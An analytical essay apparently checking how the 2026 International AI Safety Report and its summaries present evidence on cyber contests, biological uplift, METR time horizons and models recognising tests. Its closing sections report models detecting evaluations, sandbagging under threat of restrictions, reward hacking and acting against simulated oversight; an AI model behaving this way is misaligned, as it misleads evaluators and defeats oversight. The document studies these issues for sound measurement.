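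These experiments show that a skilled attacker can succeed, but governments also need to know how often a safeguard prevents harm in practice. Measuring that would require records of both failed and successful attempts, and incident reporting remains patchy. Bengio also attributes this lack of evidence to developers changing and releasing models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

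The same uncertainty applies to Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, in which developers say how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues found that these frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those used in aviation and nuclear power. No standardised external audits check whether companies comply with them. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies did best at measures such as watermarking and worst at protecting their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. Twelve companies had a framework by late 2025, but for now that is better evidence of their intentions than of safety.

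### How the writers express certainty

Bengio and colleagues express certainty in ordinary words, such as "robust", "strong", "early", "mixed" or "limited" for evidence and "plausible" or "likely" for outcomes. Their glossary defines none of these words.

The closest thing to a graded scale is the table on cyber threats. The writers judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords and other sensitive data, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. Its contribution to data theft "appears to be limited". Phishing gets the stronger wording because AI systems are clearly capable of it and several sources report that multiple attackers use AI for it. For influence operations, the writers give only the second reason. Their wording is sometimes stronger than that of an individual source. For example,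 a Microsoft report they quote on identity-based attacks says only that the increase "may reflect" greater use of AI.

Each risk section also has a passage called "Evidence gaps", which explains what researchers do not know and often why. For cyberattacks, the main difficulty is attribution, because an increase in recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection, and incident reports rarely distinguish the two. For loss of control, researchers lack both detailed models of how the danger would develop and agreed thresholds for when it would become serious. A research funder could use these passages to decide what work to commission.

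Another recurring passage, "Challenges for policymakers", presents the uncertainty as a choice without recommending an answer. Officials who restrict cyber tools may hinder defenders as well as attackers. Keeping AI out of critical systems may mean losing some of its benefits, while allowing it in means relying on safeguards that may be inadequate. These passages help officials prepare for a decision, but they seldom indicate which of the two dangers has better evidence.

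When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report usually describes the camps and sometimes explains what divides them. It attributes the disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Explaining the disagreement this way is more useful than averaging opinions, because readers can check each expectation as systems develop.

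It is harder to judge how many researchers hold each view. On secret tampering with AI systems, for example, the writers contrast people who expect it to become a greater danger with "other researchers" who think security measures will suffice. The only reference for the second view is also one of the two references for the first. A single paper can discuss both positions, but the reader cannot tell from it how widely the second is held.

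### Comparison with the IPCC's scale

The IPCC gives such words fixed meanings. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. For findings they can quantify, they can also use a scale of probability, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

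An official who has worked on climate policy might read the Report's "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but nothing in the Report's front matter or glossary supports that reading. Without a common scale, readers cannot tell whether "strong evidence" in one section is as strong as in another, or whether a change of wording between editions reflects new evidence or a new writer. Nobody can check later whether the findings called "likely" turned out true about as often as they should have.

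The section on biological risks shows how a scale could help. In one heading, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence that AI gives people real help "mixed". A few pages later, they write that controlled studies and new benchmarks "suggest" AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies must confirm this. The evidence is one recent study that found a substantial effect and earlier studies that found small effects or none. The earlier studies all used older models, and some had few participants. An IPCC author would probably have had to use a single rating, such as "limited evidence, low agreement", in both places.

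But a rating can also hide why a finding is uncertain. Both this finding and the likelihood of losing control of AI might be rated "low confidence", even though a larger experiment could settle much of the question about this finding within a year. The disagreement about loss of control concerns systems that do not exist yet, so no experiment on current models can resolve it. The Report's longer explanations make this difference clear. They also avoid giving numbers to events for which researchers have neither the long record nor the well-tested model that climate scientists often have.

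The International AI Safety Report could keep its explanations and still adopt half of the IPCC's method, the ratings of evidence and agreement, which do not require anyone to estimate a probability. If it rated the main findings of each section this way and defined the ratings in the front matter, officials could compare risks and later editions could record what had changed.

### From the full section to the press release

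Few ministers will read all seven pages on cyberattacks. They are more likely to see the "Key information" box at the start of the section, the four sentences on the subject in the executive summary, or the press release. The Chair's office issued the release through PR Newswire as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), so its wording does not come from journalists. The table compares how each version treats the same evidence.

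| Version | Competition result | Use by attackers | Has AI made attacks more frequent or severe? | Fully autonomous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text of the section | An AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had added | AI developers named as the source on state-linked groups | Effect on frequency unknown | None reported |
| Key information box | 77% of flaws in real software; top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams | "Strong evidence" | Uncertain | None reported |
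| Executive summary | 77% of flaws in real software | Stated as fact | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Press release | Top 5% of teams | Stated as fact | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The competition result changes the most. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, the organisers added flaws to real software and competitors used AI systems to find them. One system found 77% of the added flaws, as well as some the organisers had not added. The organisers could calculate that percentage because they knew how many flaws they had added. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent identified 77% of the flaws "present in real software", which nobody could have measured because the total number of flaws in real software is unknown.

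The ranking appears in the Key information box but not in the section's main text. It may also combine two competitions, because a field of mostly human teams doesn't match a final in which the competitors used AI systems. The press release includes only the ranking.

Some of the omitted qualifiers would have made the news sound less alarming. The main text and the box both say that, as of late 2025, no one had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, and that AI's effect on the overall number or severity of attacks is uncertain. The executive summary omits both points and says instead that attackers and defenders might benefit equally or unequally from AI. The press release also omits that uncertainty, but it mentions underground markets for AI hacking tools, which the executive summary leaves out.

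The treatment of biological weapons is more careful. Every version says that developers acted because they could not rule out that a model would help novices. The qualifier probably remained because the sentence would not explain what the companies did without it. The caveats about cyberattacks are in separate sentences, so an editor can delete them and the remaining text will still be grammatical.

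The press release can also give readers a different impression of how capable AI is than the report does. In a list of developments near the front of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. According to the press release on PR Newswire, agents can complete some tasks that take a programmer multiple hours. Both statements can be true, since an agent may occasionally complete a task that it usually fails. But the press release gives a much longer task length without mentioning that the standard of success may be lower.

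Shorter versions have to leave things out, but accuracy does not always take more space. Replacing "present" with "planted" would have made the executive summary's sentence about the competition correct without making it longer.

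## Worked examples: biological and cyber tests

The 2026 Report's main findings on misuse depend on a fairly small number of test results, from comparisons of AI models with virologists, safety tests that AI companies ran before releasing models in 2025, and hacking contests. In biology, the Report mostly keeps the original numbers but omits some of the information readers need to interpret them. In cyber, it credits one AI agent with a result that seven teams achieved together, and apparently merges that result with one from an unrelated contest.

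### Models against experts

The 2025 Report already compared models with human experts. In a note at the front, Bengio described early results for OpenAI's model o3, which the company had shared after the writers finished. o3 beat many, but not all, experts on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio thought these results mattered for biological risk because earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of that risk. But he warned that there was no public information about o3's real-world capabilities, and nothing "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks.

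The 2025 virology test came closer to laboratory work. Researchers compared AI models with expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, which means working out why a procedure failed and how to correct it. One model, o3, outperformed 94% of the experts.

The wording of this result changed between editions. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) reported that "current language models" did better than 94% of "tested subject experts". In the main text of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues name o3 and compare it with 94% of "domain experts". The new wording is more precise in crediting one model instead of several, but it drops the word "tested", which turns a result about the experts who took part into a claim about experts in general.

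How much this matters depends on how many experts took part. Suppose a model beat 47 out of 50 experts, or 94%. Even if those 50 were a random sample of all virologists, the true share of virologists the model would beat could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%. People who agree to sit a test are rarely a random sample, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

The missing score is a more serious omission. Neither edition's sentence gives o3's score, the experts' scores, or the number of questions or people, so an official can't tell whether o3 was usually right or only wrong less often than the virologists. Suppose that nearly all the experts answer 20 out of 100 hard questions correctly and a model answers 40. The model beats them but is still wrong more often than right, so a novice who relied on it would often get bad advice.

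A chart in the 2026 Report has a similar problem. It shows models' scores on several biology and chemistry benchmarks as a percentage of the experts' performance, so 100% means that a model equalled the experts, not that it answered everything correctly. According to the caption, the best models "approach or exceed" expert performance on "a range of" these benchmarks. According to the Key information box at the start of the section, models "match or exceed" it on "many" benchmarks. The claim in the box is stronger, because a model that approaches the experts' level has not yet matched it. All the data in the chart come from three AI companies.

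The box does keep the most important caveat, so even someone who reads nothing else will learn that a high score is not a measure of danger. Immediately after the 94% figure, it says that the effect on real-world risk remains substantially uncertain, because making a weapon involves physical obstacles and uplift studies are hard to run.

### "Could not rule out"

Three companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, but they did so on different evidence. A box on developers' risk assessments in the 2026 Report keeps the cases apart:

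- Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but could not rule out that further testing would find some.
- OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, also without definitive evidence.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk under the company's own framework.

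The alert showed that the Google DeepMind model had knowledge relevant to making a weapon, but not that a novice could use that knowledge to make one. The other two companies acted because their tests had not settled whether a novice could.

A simple invented trial shows how a test can leave a question open. A company asks 40 novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. Twenty of them may use an AI model and 20 may use only the internet. Eight people in the first group succeed (40%) and six in the second (30%), so the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error, which indicates how much this figure would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

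√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.15,

or 15 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from −19 to +39 points. The model may have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

Suppose the company had decided in advance that an uplift of 25 points would be dangerous. It would need an interval entirely above 25 to demonstrate the danger, or entirely below 25 to exclude it. Its actual interval includes 25, so it has done neither and can truthfully announce that it "could not rule out" dangerous uplift.

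If the company repeats the trial with 500 people in each group and gets the same percentages, the standard error falls to 3 points and the interval runs from 4 to 16. The company has now shown that the model helps people with this task and has ruled out an uplift of 25 points, although the model and the measured uplift are the same as in the earlier trial. "Could not rule out" may therefore mean that a model is close to a dangerous level, or only that the test was too small to tell, and readers need to know the size of the test to distinguish the two.

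Larger trials don't remove every doubt, because the harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one. Tests of knowledge have a different limitation. A model that fails an easy virology exam probably can't give a novice much useful advice, but a pass doesn't show whether a novice could act on the model's answers. The virology result therefore makes the danger harder to rule out but doesn't demonstrate it.

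The editions mostly preserve this distinction. Neither the 2026 Report nor the press release on PR Newswire claims that tests had shown the models released in 2025 to be dangerous. But the shorter versions omit half of the finding. Bengio's note on o3 said that the evidence could neither confirm nor exclude major risks, and the box on developers says much the same about Anthropic and OpenAI. The executive summary and the press release say only that companies could not exclude the risk. A reader who isn't told that there was also no definitive evidence for it may assume that the tests suggested a danger.

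The summaries also make the three cases look more alike than they were. The Second Key Update gave the same reason for all three companies' decisions. The 2026 Report's section on biological risks opens by citing Google DeepMind's document among its sources for "could not rule out", although the box a page later describes an alert. A more accurate summary would be only a few words longer than the sentence in the executive summary: "Two developers added safeguards because their tests had neither shown nor excluded that their models could help novices make weapons, and a third because its model had reached a warning level."

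### Studies that found little or no uplift

The 2026 Report acknowledges earlier uplift studies that found small effects or none, but gives them limited weight because they tested models that are now out of date, used small samples and may have had unrepresentative participants.

These criticisms are reasonable, but the International AI Safety Report doesn't apply them evenly. A small sample can cause a study to miss a real effect. It can also cause a study to exaggerate one, because only a large measured effect will be statistically significant in a small study. For the recent study that found substantial uplift, the Report notes that the AI systems had no relevant safeguards and that the tasks were stand-ins for the real activity. It doesn't say how many people took part or who they were, so readers can't check the study for the weaknesses that count against the earlier ones.

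The positive result comes from the same Anthropic document that the report cites for the company's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic measured substantial uplift on the stand-in tasks but did not conclude that the model had reached its threshold. These two facts appear in different parts of the section, and the passage on uplift does not connect them. If it had, an official would have learned that even the company with the strongest result did not treat it as proof.

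The executive summary and the press release leave out the studies that found little or no effect. One could defend this, because a trial of an old model reveals little about a new one. Without the old trials, however, the published evidence from uplift studies of recent models consisted of one company's study of its own product, and the summaries leave out that fact too.

The clearest exaggeration in biology came earlier, in the First Key Update, where a summary box presents a disputed possibility as a current fact. In the box, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". In the text below, they wrote only that preliminary evaluations indicate AI "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons, and that the evidence is limited and contested. The corresponding box in the 2026 Report is more careful, stating that models can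 provide relevant information and that the effect on risk is uncertain.

### Who found 77% of the flaws

According to the 2026 executive summary, one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. The section on cyberattacks cites the organiser's announcement and the winning team's technical report for this figure, but both contradict the claim that a single agent achieved it.

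The competition was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software with no human help. Seven teams reached the final in 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 different flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA first said that there were 70 planted flaws, which made the share found 77%, and the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported the result that way. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in an editor's note, which raises the share to 86%.

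*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winners' report, lists each team's results. The winners' own system found 43 of 70 flaws, or 61%. The next best found 41 and the worst found one. On the corrected total, the winning system's share would be about 68%.

| Version | Who found the flaws | Which flaws | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, original figures | Seven teams together | Planted | 54 of 70 (77%) |
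| DARPA, corrected figures | Seven teams together | Planted | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Kim and colleagues | Best single system | Planted | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| First Key Update | "One AI system" | "Synthetic" | 77% |
| 2026 Report, main text | "One AI system" | Introduced by the organisers | 77% |
| 2026 Report, executive summary | "An AI agent" | "Present in real software" | 77% |

By October 2025 the series had described seven systems as one, and the mistake remained after the 2026 Report was reviewed. Only the shorter 2026 versions make the second mistake, which is to describe planted flaws as if they were natural. The executive summary contains both mistakes, so changing "present" to "planted" would not be enough to correct it.

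A coincidence may have made the first mistake harder to notice. The First Key Update states that "one AI system" found 77% of the planted flaws and repaired 61%. The seven teams together repaired 43 flaws, or 61% of the original total, and the winning system alone found 43. Anyone who checked the update against the winners' results would have seen 61% there too, but for flaws found, not repaired.

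The writers are less to blame for the outdated total. DARPA's note has no date, and Kim and colleagues were still using 70 in September 2025, so the correction may have come too late for the First Key Update and perhaps for the 2026 Report.

#### What the AI added

The phrase "AI agent" also doesn't explain how the systems worked. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers had been on the winning team, so they had an interest in the contest's reputation, but some of their findings are unflattering. Every team combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without a language model, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (54%).

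This comparison favours fuzzing in one respect, because the researchers ran it in laboratory conditions, while the teams' systems had to handle many projects at once for 143 hours without help. Two of the strongest systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because a very large project overwhelmed their storage. Some low counts may therefore be due more to crashes than to an inability to find flaws.

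The teams' systems also found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change to search for a flaw, which narrows the search considerably. Language models did contribute, but an official who reads that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws will probably credit AI with the whole result.

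Most of the planted flaws were, sensibly, new handmade variations on past flaws, so that a language model could not simply recall the answer from its training data. But in some projects the organisers intended the flaws to test repair more than discovery, and fuzzing could find them easily. A percentage from this contest measures success on a particular mixture of easy and hard flaws, and wouldn't apply to software in general even if a single system had achieved it.

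#### How much the mistakes matter

The executive summary's broader claim, that AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities, remains true. DARPA reports that, besides the planted flaws, the teams found 18 that were already in the real software. These are better evidence for the claim than the 77% figure. The main text mentions them without saying how many there were, and the executive summary leaves them out.

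AI systems have since become much better at this work, so officials who believed the figure did not overestimate AI for long. But the mistake would distort any measurement of progress. If a single system found 80% of the flaws in a comparable contest, readers of the executive summary would see a gain of three percentage points, when the gain over the best single system of 2025 would be twelve points on the corrected total.

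A correct version could read, "In a 2025 contest, seven AI-based systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real software, and the best single system found 43."

### The "top 5% of teams"

The PR Newswire press release gives this ranking without the 77% figure, but Bengio and colleagues combine the two in the Key information box. The ranking can't have come from DARPA's contest, because the box refers to over 400 teams and the contest began with 42, with seven in the final.

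The box gives no source, but its numbers match another contest, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), which the report cites elsewhere in the same section. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the contest in March 2025 with the training company Hack The Box. Human and AI teams had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The best AI team solved 19 and came 20th out of 403 registered teams, which put it in the top 5%.

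This time a single AI team did achieve the result, but the figure depends on which teams are counted. Only 158 of the registered teams solved anything, and Petrov and Volkov point out that 20th place is in the top 13% of those. The other 245 may have included beginners who gave up and people who never started, so beating them shows very little.

The puzzles also suited AI. To make the pilot easy for AI teams to enter, the organisers chose tasks that a system could complete without interacting with other machines. They set the difficulty so that one of their own AI agents would solve about half. The puzzles were too easy to separate the best teams. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20, so the best AI team was first among those that missed one. Petrov and Volkov list four AI agents with 19 solutions, ranked 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd and separated only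 by speed. The two organisers' accounts differ slightly, as Hack The Box counts five.

A week later, the same leading AI team entered a much larger Hack The Box competition with a wider variety of tasks. It solved 20 out of 62 and came 859th out of 8,129 registered teams. Petrov and Volkov call this the top 10%, but it is closer to the top 11% of registered teams and about the top 21% of teams that solved anything. Results also varied in other 2025 contests. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that its model often finished in the top 25% but trailed the best human teams on the hardest challenges. The main text of the 2026 Report describes one AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one.

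The press release therefore cited one of the better results from a wide range and called the contest "major", although it was a pilot with 20 puzzles and the word better fits DARPA's challenge or the larger Hack The Box event. The evidence at the time supported the claim that AI could match strong human teams on some kinds of puzzle, but a reader of the press release would reasonably conclude that AI had become nearly as good as the best human hackers in general.

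The contest was still a useful kind of test. Petrov and Volkov held it because laboratories often fail to draw out everything a model can do. For example, GPT-4o had solved up to 40% of the tasks in a popular cyber benchmark, and other researchers raised this to 92% after working for five weeks on how to use the model. Offering prize money to outside teams is a cheap way to find abilities that laboratories miss. The number and type of puzzles that AI teams solved would have been more informative to a government than the teams' rank.

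### Checks for anyone summarising a test

Most of these mistakes would have been cheap to prevent. Before publishing a sentence about a test, its writer could do the following:

1. Write out the fraction behind each percentage, with a note of who or what achieved it. "54 of 70 planted flaws, all teams" is hard to turn into a claim about one agent.
2. Open the results table in every source cited for the number, and find out why any two of them differ.
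3. Look at the original page again just before publication, in case the organiser has corrected it.
4. Give a score alongside any rank, and count only competitors who made a serious attempt.
5. Describe an inconclusive safety test in both directions, including what it failed to show and what it failed to exclude, and give its size.
6. Ask the same questions about sample size, participants and age of studies that found an effect as of studies that found none.
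7. Give each contest or study its own sentence, and keep the citation attached when the sentence moves into a box, an executive summary or a press release.
8. Send the final wording to someone who ran the test and ask whether it is true.

Only the last check requires another person's time, and it should usually take a few minutes. The organisers of DARPA's contest could have corrected the sentence about the 77% in a one-line reply.

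## Worked examples: tests of autonomy and of behaviour under testing

A summary that copies every number correctly can still mislead if it leaves out a choice that produced the number. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions with little human help) can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A different choice would have given a figure of over two hours from the same test data.

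### How the measurement works

The figure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, however long the AI takes.

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks in software and AI research. One of the easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience tried most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took a total of 2,529 hours. The researchers used the average time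 of the successful attempts (the geometric mean) as the length of each task, and estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no such timings.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. They succeeded less often as tasks got longer, so the researchers could fit a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, h, is the model's "50% time horizon". When a task's length equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the formula gives a success rate of one half. To find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

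t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, this 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

### Half an hour or two hours

In their section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues report that the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on those lasting about 25 minutes. These figures match METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The "half an hour" at the front of the 2026 Report is therefore the 80% figure, rounded up slightly.

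GPT-5's two results determine its curve (β is about 0.8), so anyone can calculate the length for other success rates.

| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 12½ hours | Calculated from the curve |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | under 4 minutes | Calculated from the curve |

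The calculated rows are only illustrations. Kwa and colleagues warn that they have too little data to measure very high success rates, such as 95%, with confidence. But a writer could use any row to complete the sentence "AI can do tasks that take a person…", and it would read as a plain fact.

The series has used two of the rows. In the First Key Update of October 2025, Bengio used the 50% rate and reported that the best performance had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Four months later the headline figure, from the other row, was half an hour. An official who remembered only the two numbers might think AI had become much worse at coding. The press release's "multiple hours" is closer to the 50% figure. The apparent speed of progress also changed, from more than sixfold in a year to more than threefold. The second figure is imprecise because the starting point was given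 only as "under ten minutes".

An 80% success rate is a sensible choice for readers who are deciding whether to give work to an agent, though "reliably" is too strong a word for a system that fails one time in five. Bengio and colleagues concede in a later section that 80% is probably too low for many professional settings. The rate is also an average over many tasks. A model could reach it by always completing four-fifths of the tasks of a given length and never completing the rest, or by completing every task four times in five. The first model would be easier to manage, because its users could learn which tasks not to give it.

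For an official who worries about misuse, even an 80% success rate may be too strict a threshold, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89%. The real figure would be lower, since a model may fail a particular task every time. But a tool that usually fails can still be dangerous, so a single headline number can't serve both kinds of reader.

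### Objections to the measure

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer half an hour might therefore take a maintainer between two and six minutes, so the amount of work described in the 2026 Report's sentence could differ greatly depending on which of them "a human programmer" refers to.

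This difference helps explain the 19% slowdown among experienced programmers who used AI tools. According to the First Key Update, the 16 developers were working on large, complex projects they already knew well, so making a change themselves may have been quicker than explaining it to an AI model.

The human comparison can also make the models look worse than they were. The professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues used only the times from the successful attempts. A model with a 50% success rate on such tasks wasn't necessarily doing worse than the people.

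Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. They found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues warn that tasks without messy features may overstate progress, but they don't mention the similar rates of improvement there. These results suggest that the measure overstates what models can do at any given time more than it overstates how fast they improve. Kwa and colleagues accept that improvement could still be slower across the full range of a software engineer's work.

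Automatic scoring causes a more serious problem, because it counts a task as complete when the output passes the automatic tests. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a small trial in which an agent worked on real software tasks taken from the experiment with experienced programmers. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A model with a time horizon of two hours can therefore still produce work that nearly always needs more work from a person.

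AI also does unusually well at software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and uses less detailed data to extend the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. In the First Key Update, Bengio reported that AI seemed to be improving in those two fields at a similar rate to software, but that it performed worse in them and the evidence was weaker. The headline in the 2026 Report mentions only coding, which avoids this problem.

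The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty in any field. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, points out that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly does others that would take people extremely long. Human time can't explain every improvement in AI. But the paper also defends the measure, because human time allows comparison between very different tasks and produces a strikingly clear trend, which suggests that it captures something real.

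#### Better for forecasts than for headlines

The trend barely depends on the success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80% horizon every 204 days. They are more confident in this growth rate than in any one model's figure. Their tasks may have been too easy or too hard, but that would shift every model's figure in the same direction. Even if all the lengths were ten times too long, the date when AI reached a given length would move by only about 3.3 doublings, or less than two years.

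The 2026 Report's headline is for readers who need to know what AI can do this year. They can't tolerate an error of that size, though someone forecasting the next decade could.

The forecasts are also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months to project that agents could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. METR had already noted in July 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Going from 25 minutes to an eight-hour working day at an 80% success rate takes a little over four doublings, or about 30 months at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. A government planning for the slower rate could be more than a year late if the faster one holds.

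METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the organisation updates as it tests new models, shows the 50% and 80% horizons together. The 2026 Report could have done the same in one sentence: "On well-defined software tasks, a leading model succeeded half the time on work that takes a skilled newcomer over two hours, and four times in five on work that takes 25 minutes."

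### When models recognise a test

METR's method assumes that a model does its best in a test. The 2026 Report casts some doubt on this assumption, listing among its main developments that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues call this an instance of "situational awareness", a system's ability to use information about itself or its circumstances. They define it by a system's outputs, without assuming that the system is conscious. Researchers check whether a model's answers change with the setting, or whether it mentions testing in the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer.

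Over roughly a year, the series became more confident that models can recognise when they are being tested. The 2025 Report warned generally that conditions in pre-deployment tests differ from the real world. In October 2025, Bengio wrote in the First Key Update that "a small number of studies" had documented models identifying tests and producing outputs that misled evaluators, though the evidence came mainly from laboratories. By February 2026, according to the main text of the section on loss of control, leading models were "starting to reliably demonstrate instances" of situational awareness. The box at the head of that section makes the stronger claim that they "regularly" identify test prompts as tests.

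New evidence may justify part of this change. For the sentence in the main text, Bengio and colleagues cite the system cards of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and three research papers, one of them called *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. But "more common" and "regularly" are claims about frequency, and the section gives no figures from any of these sources for how many models researchers tested or how often each one recognised a test. Readers therefore can't check the claim against the next edition.

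The section gives two excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, taken from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues. In one test, the researchers told o3 that a high score on some questions could lead to the removal of its knowledge. In the other, they gave it unrealistic tasks and checked whether it would falsely mark them as done. Both excerpts mention that the situation might be a test. In the second, this follows a remark that the tasks made no sense, and a sensible person would probably have suspected the same. Models may therefore recognise some tests because they are clumsily designed, which researchers can improve.

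Excerpts from tests also can't show that a model *distinguishes* tests from real use, because they leave out false alarms. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a possible test in 600 of 1,000 tests and 500 of 1,000 ordinary conversations. That is a 60% rate in tests, but 500 of the 1,100 mentions, or 45%, are false alarms. A useful summary would give both rates.

#### Which way the error runs

Bengio and colleagues treat recognising tests and exploiting loopholes as one problem that could hide dangerous capabilities. A model exploits a loophole, or "reward hacks", when it scores well by a shortcut without doing what the testers intended. In a test of ability, this makes the model look *more* capable than it is. It hides a danger mainly in tests of behaviour, where a model could earn a good safety score without being safe.

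A model that sandbags scores below its real ability on a test. In some of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models sandbagged after a warning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their release. If something similar happened in an ordinary test, the developer could underestimate the model's ability.

For a synthesis, the most troublesome case is a model that behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases in real use but in only 1% of recognised tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of

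0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.45%, about half the earlier figure, although users are no safer. A yearly report that relied on such tests would record an improvement, and adding more studies of this kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

Researchers could publish separate results for the runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a test and the runs in which it doesn't. This would only partly help, because a model might adjust to a test without mentioning it. The First Key Update cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Records of how systems behave in real use would avoid the problem, but the 2026 Report has far fewer of those to draw on.

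#### The case that laboratories exaggerate

Laboratory experiments can also make models look worse than they are. Researchers who study deceptive behaviour usually set up situations likely to produce it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models acted against simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". This may show only that models follow extreme instructions too literally. A few striking transcripts can also attract more attention than thousands of ordinary ones.

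Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this concern when they call for more rigorous methods. They cite *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield and colleagues that compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Critics of the ape studies thought the researchers had read too much into a few remarkable anecdotes.

The First Key Update presents both sides of the argument in its opening highlights. The 2026 Report presents both in its main text, where Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have seen only rudimentary forms of these behaviours, that the models usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that the results may not carry over to real use. The Report's executive summary and list of main developments include only the warning that tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

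One could defend part of this omission. A model can recognise a test only while someone is testing it, so a laboratory is the right place to observe that. The caveat matters more for whether a model would then hide an ability or misbehave without unusual instructions. The sentence in the executive summary should have mentioned that the evidence came from laboratories when it moved from the observation to the possible consequence.

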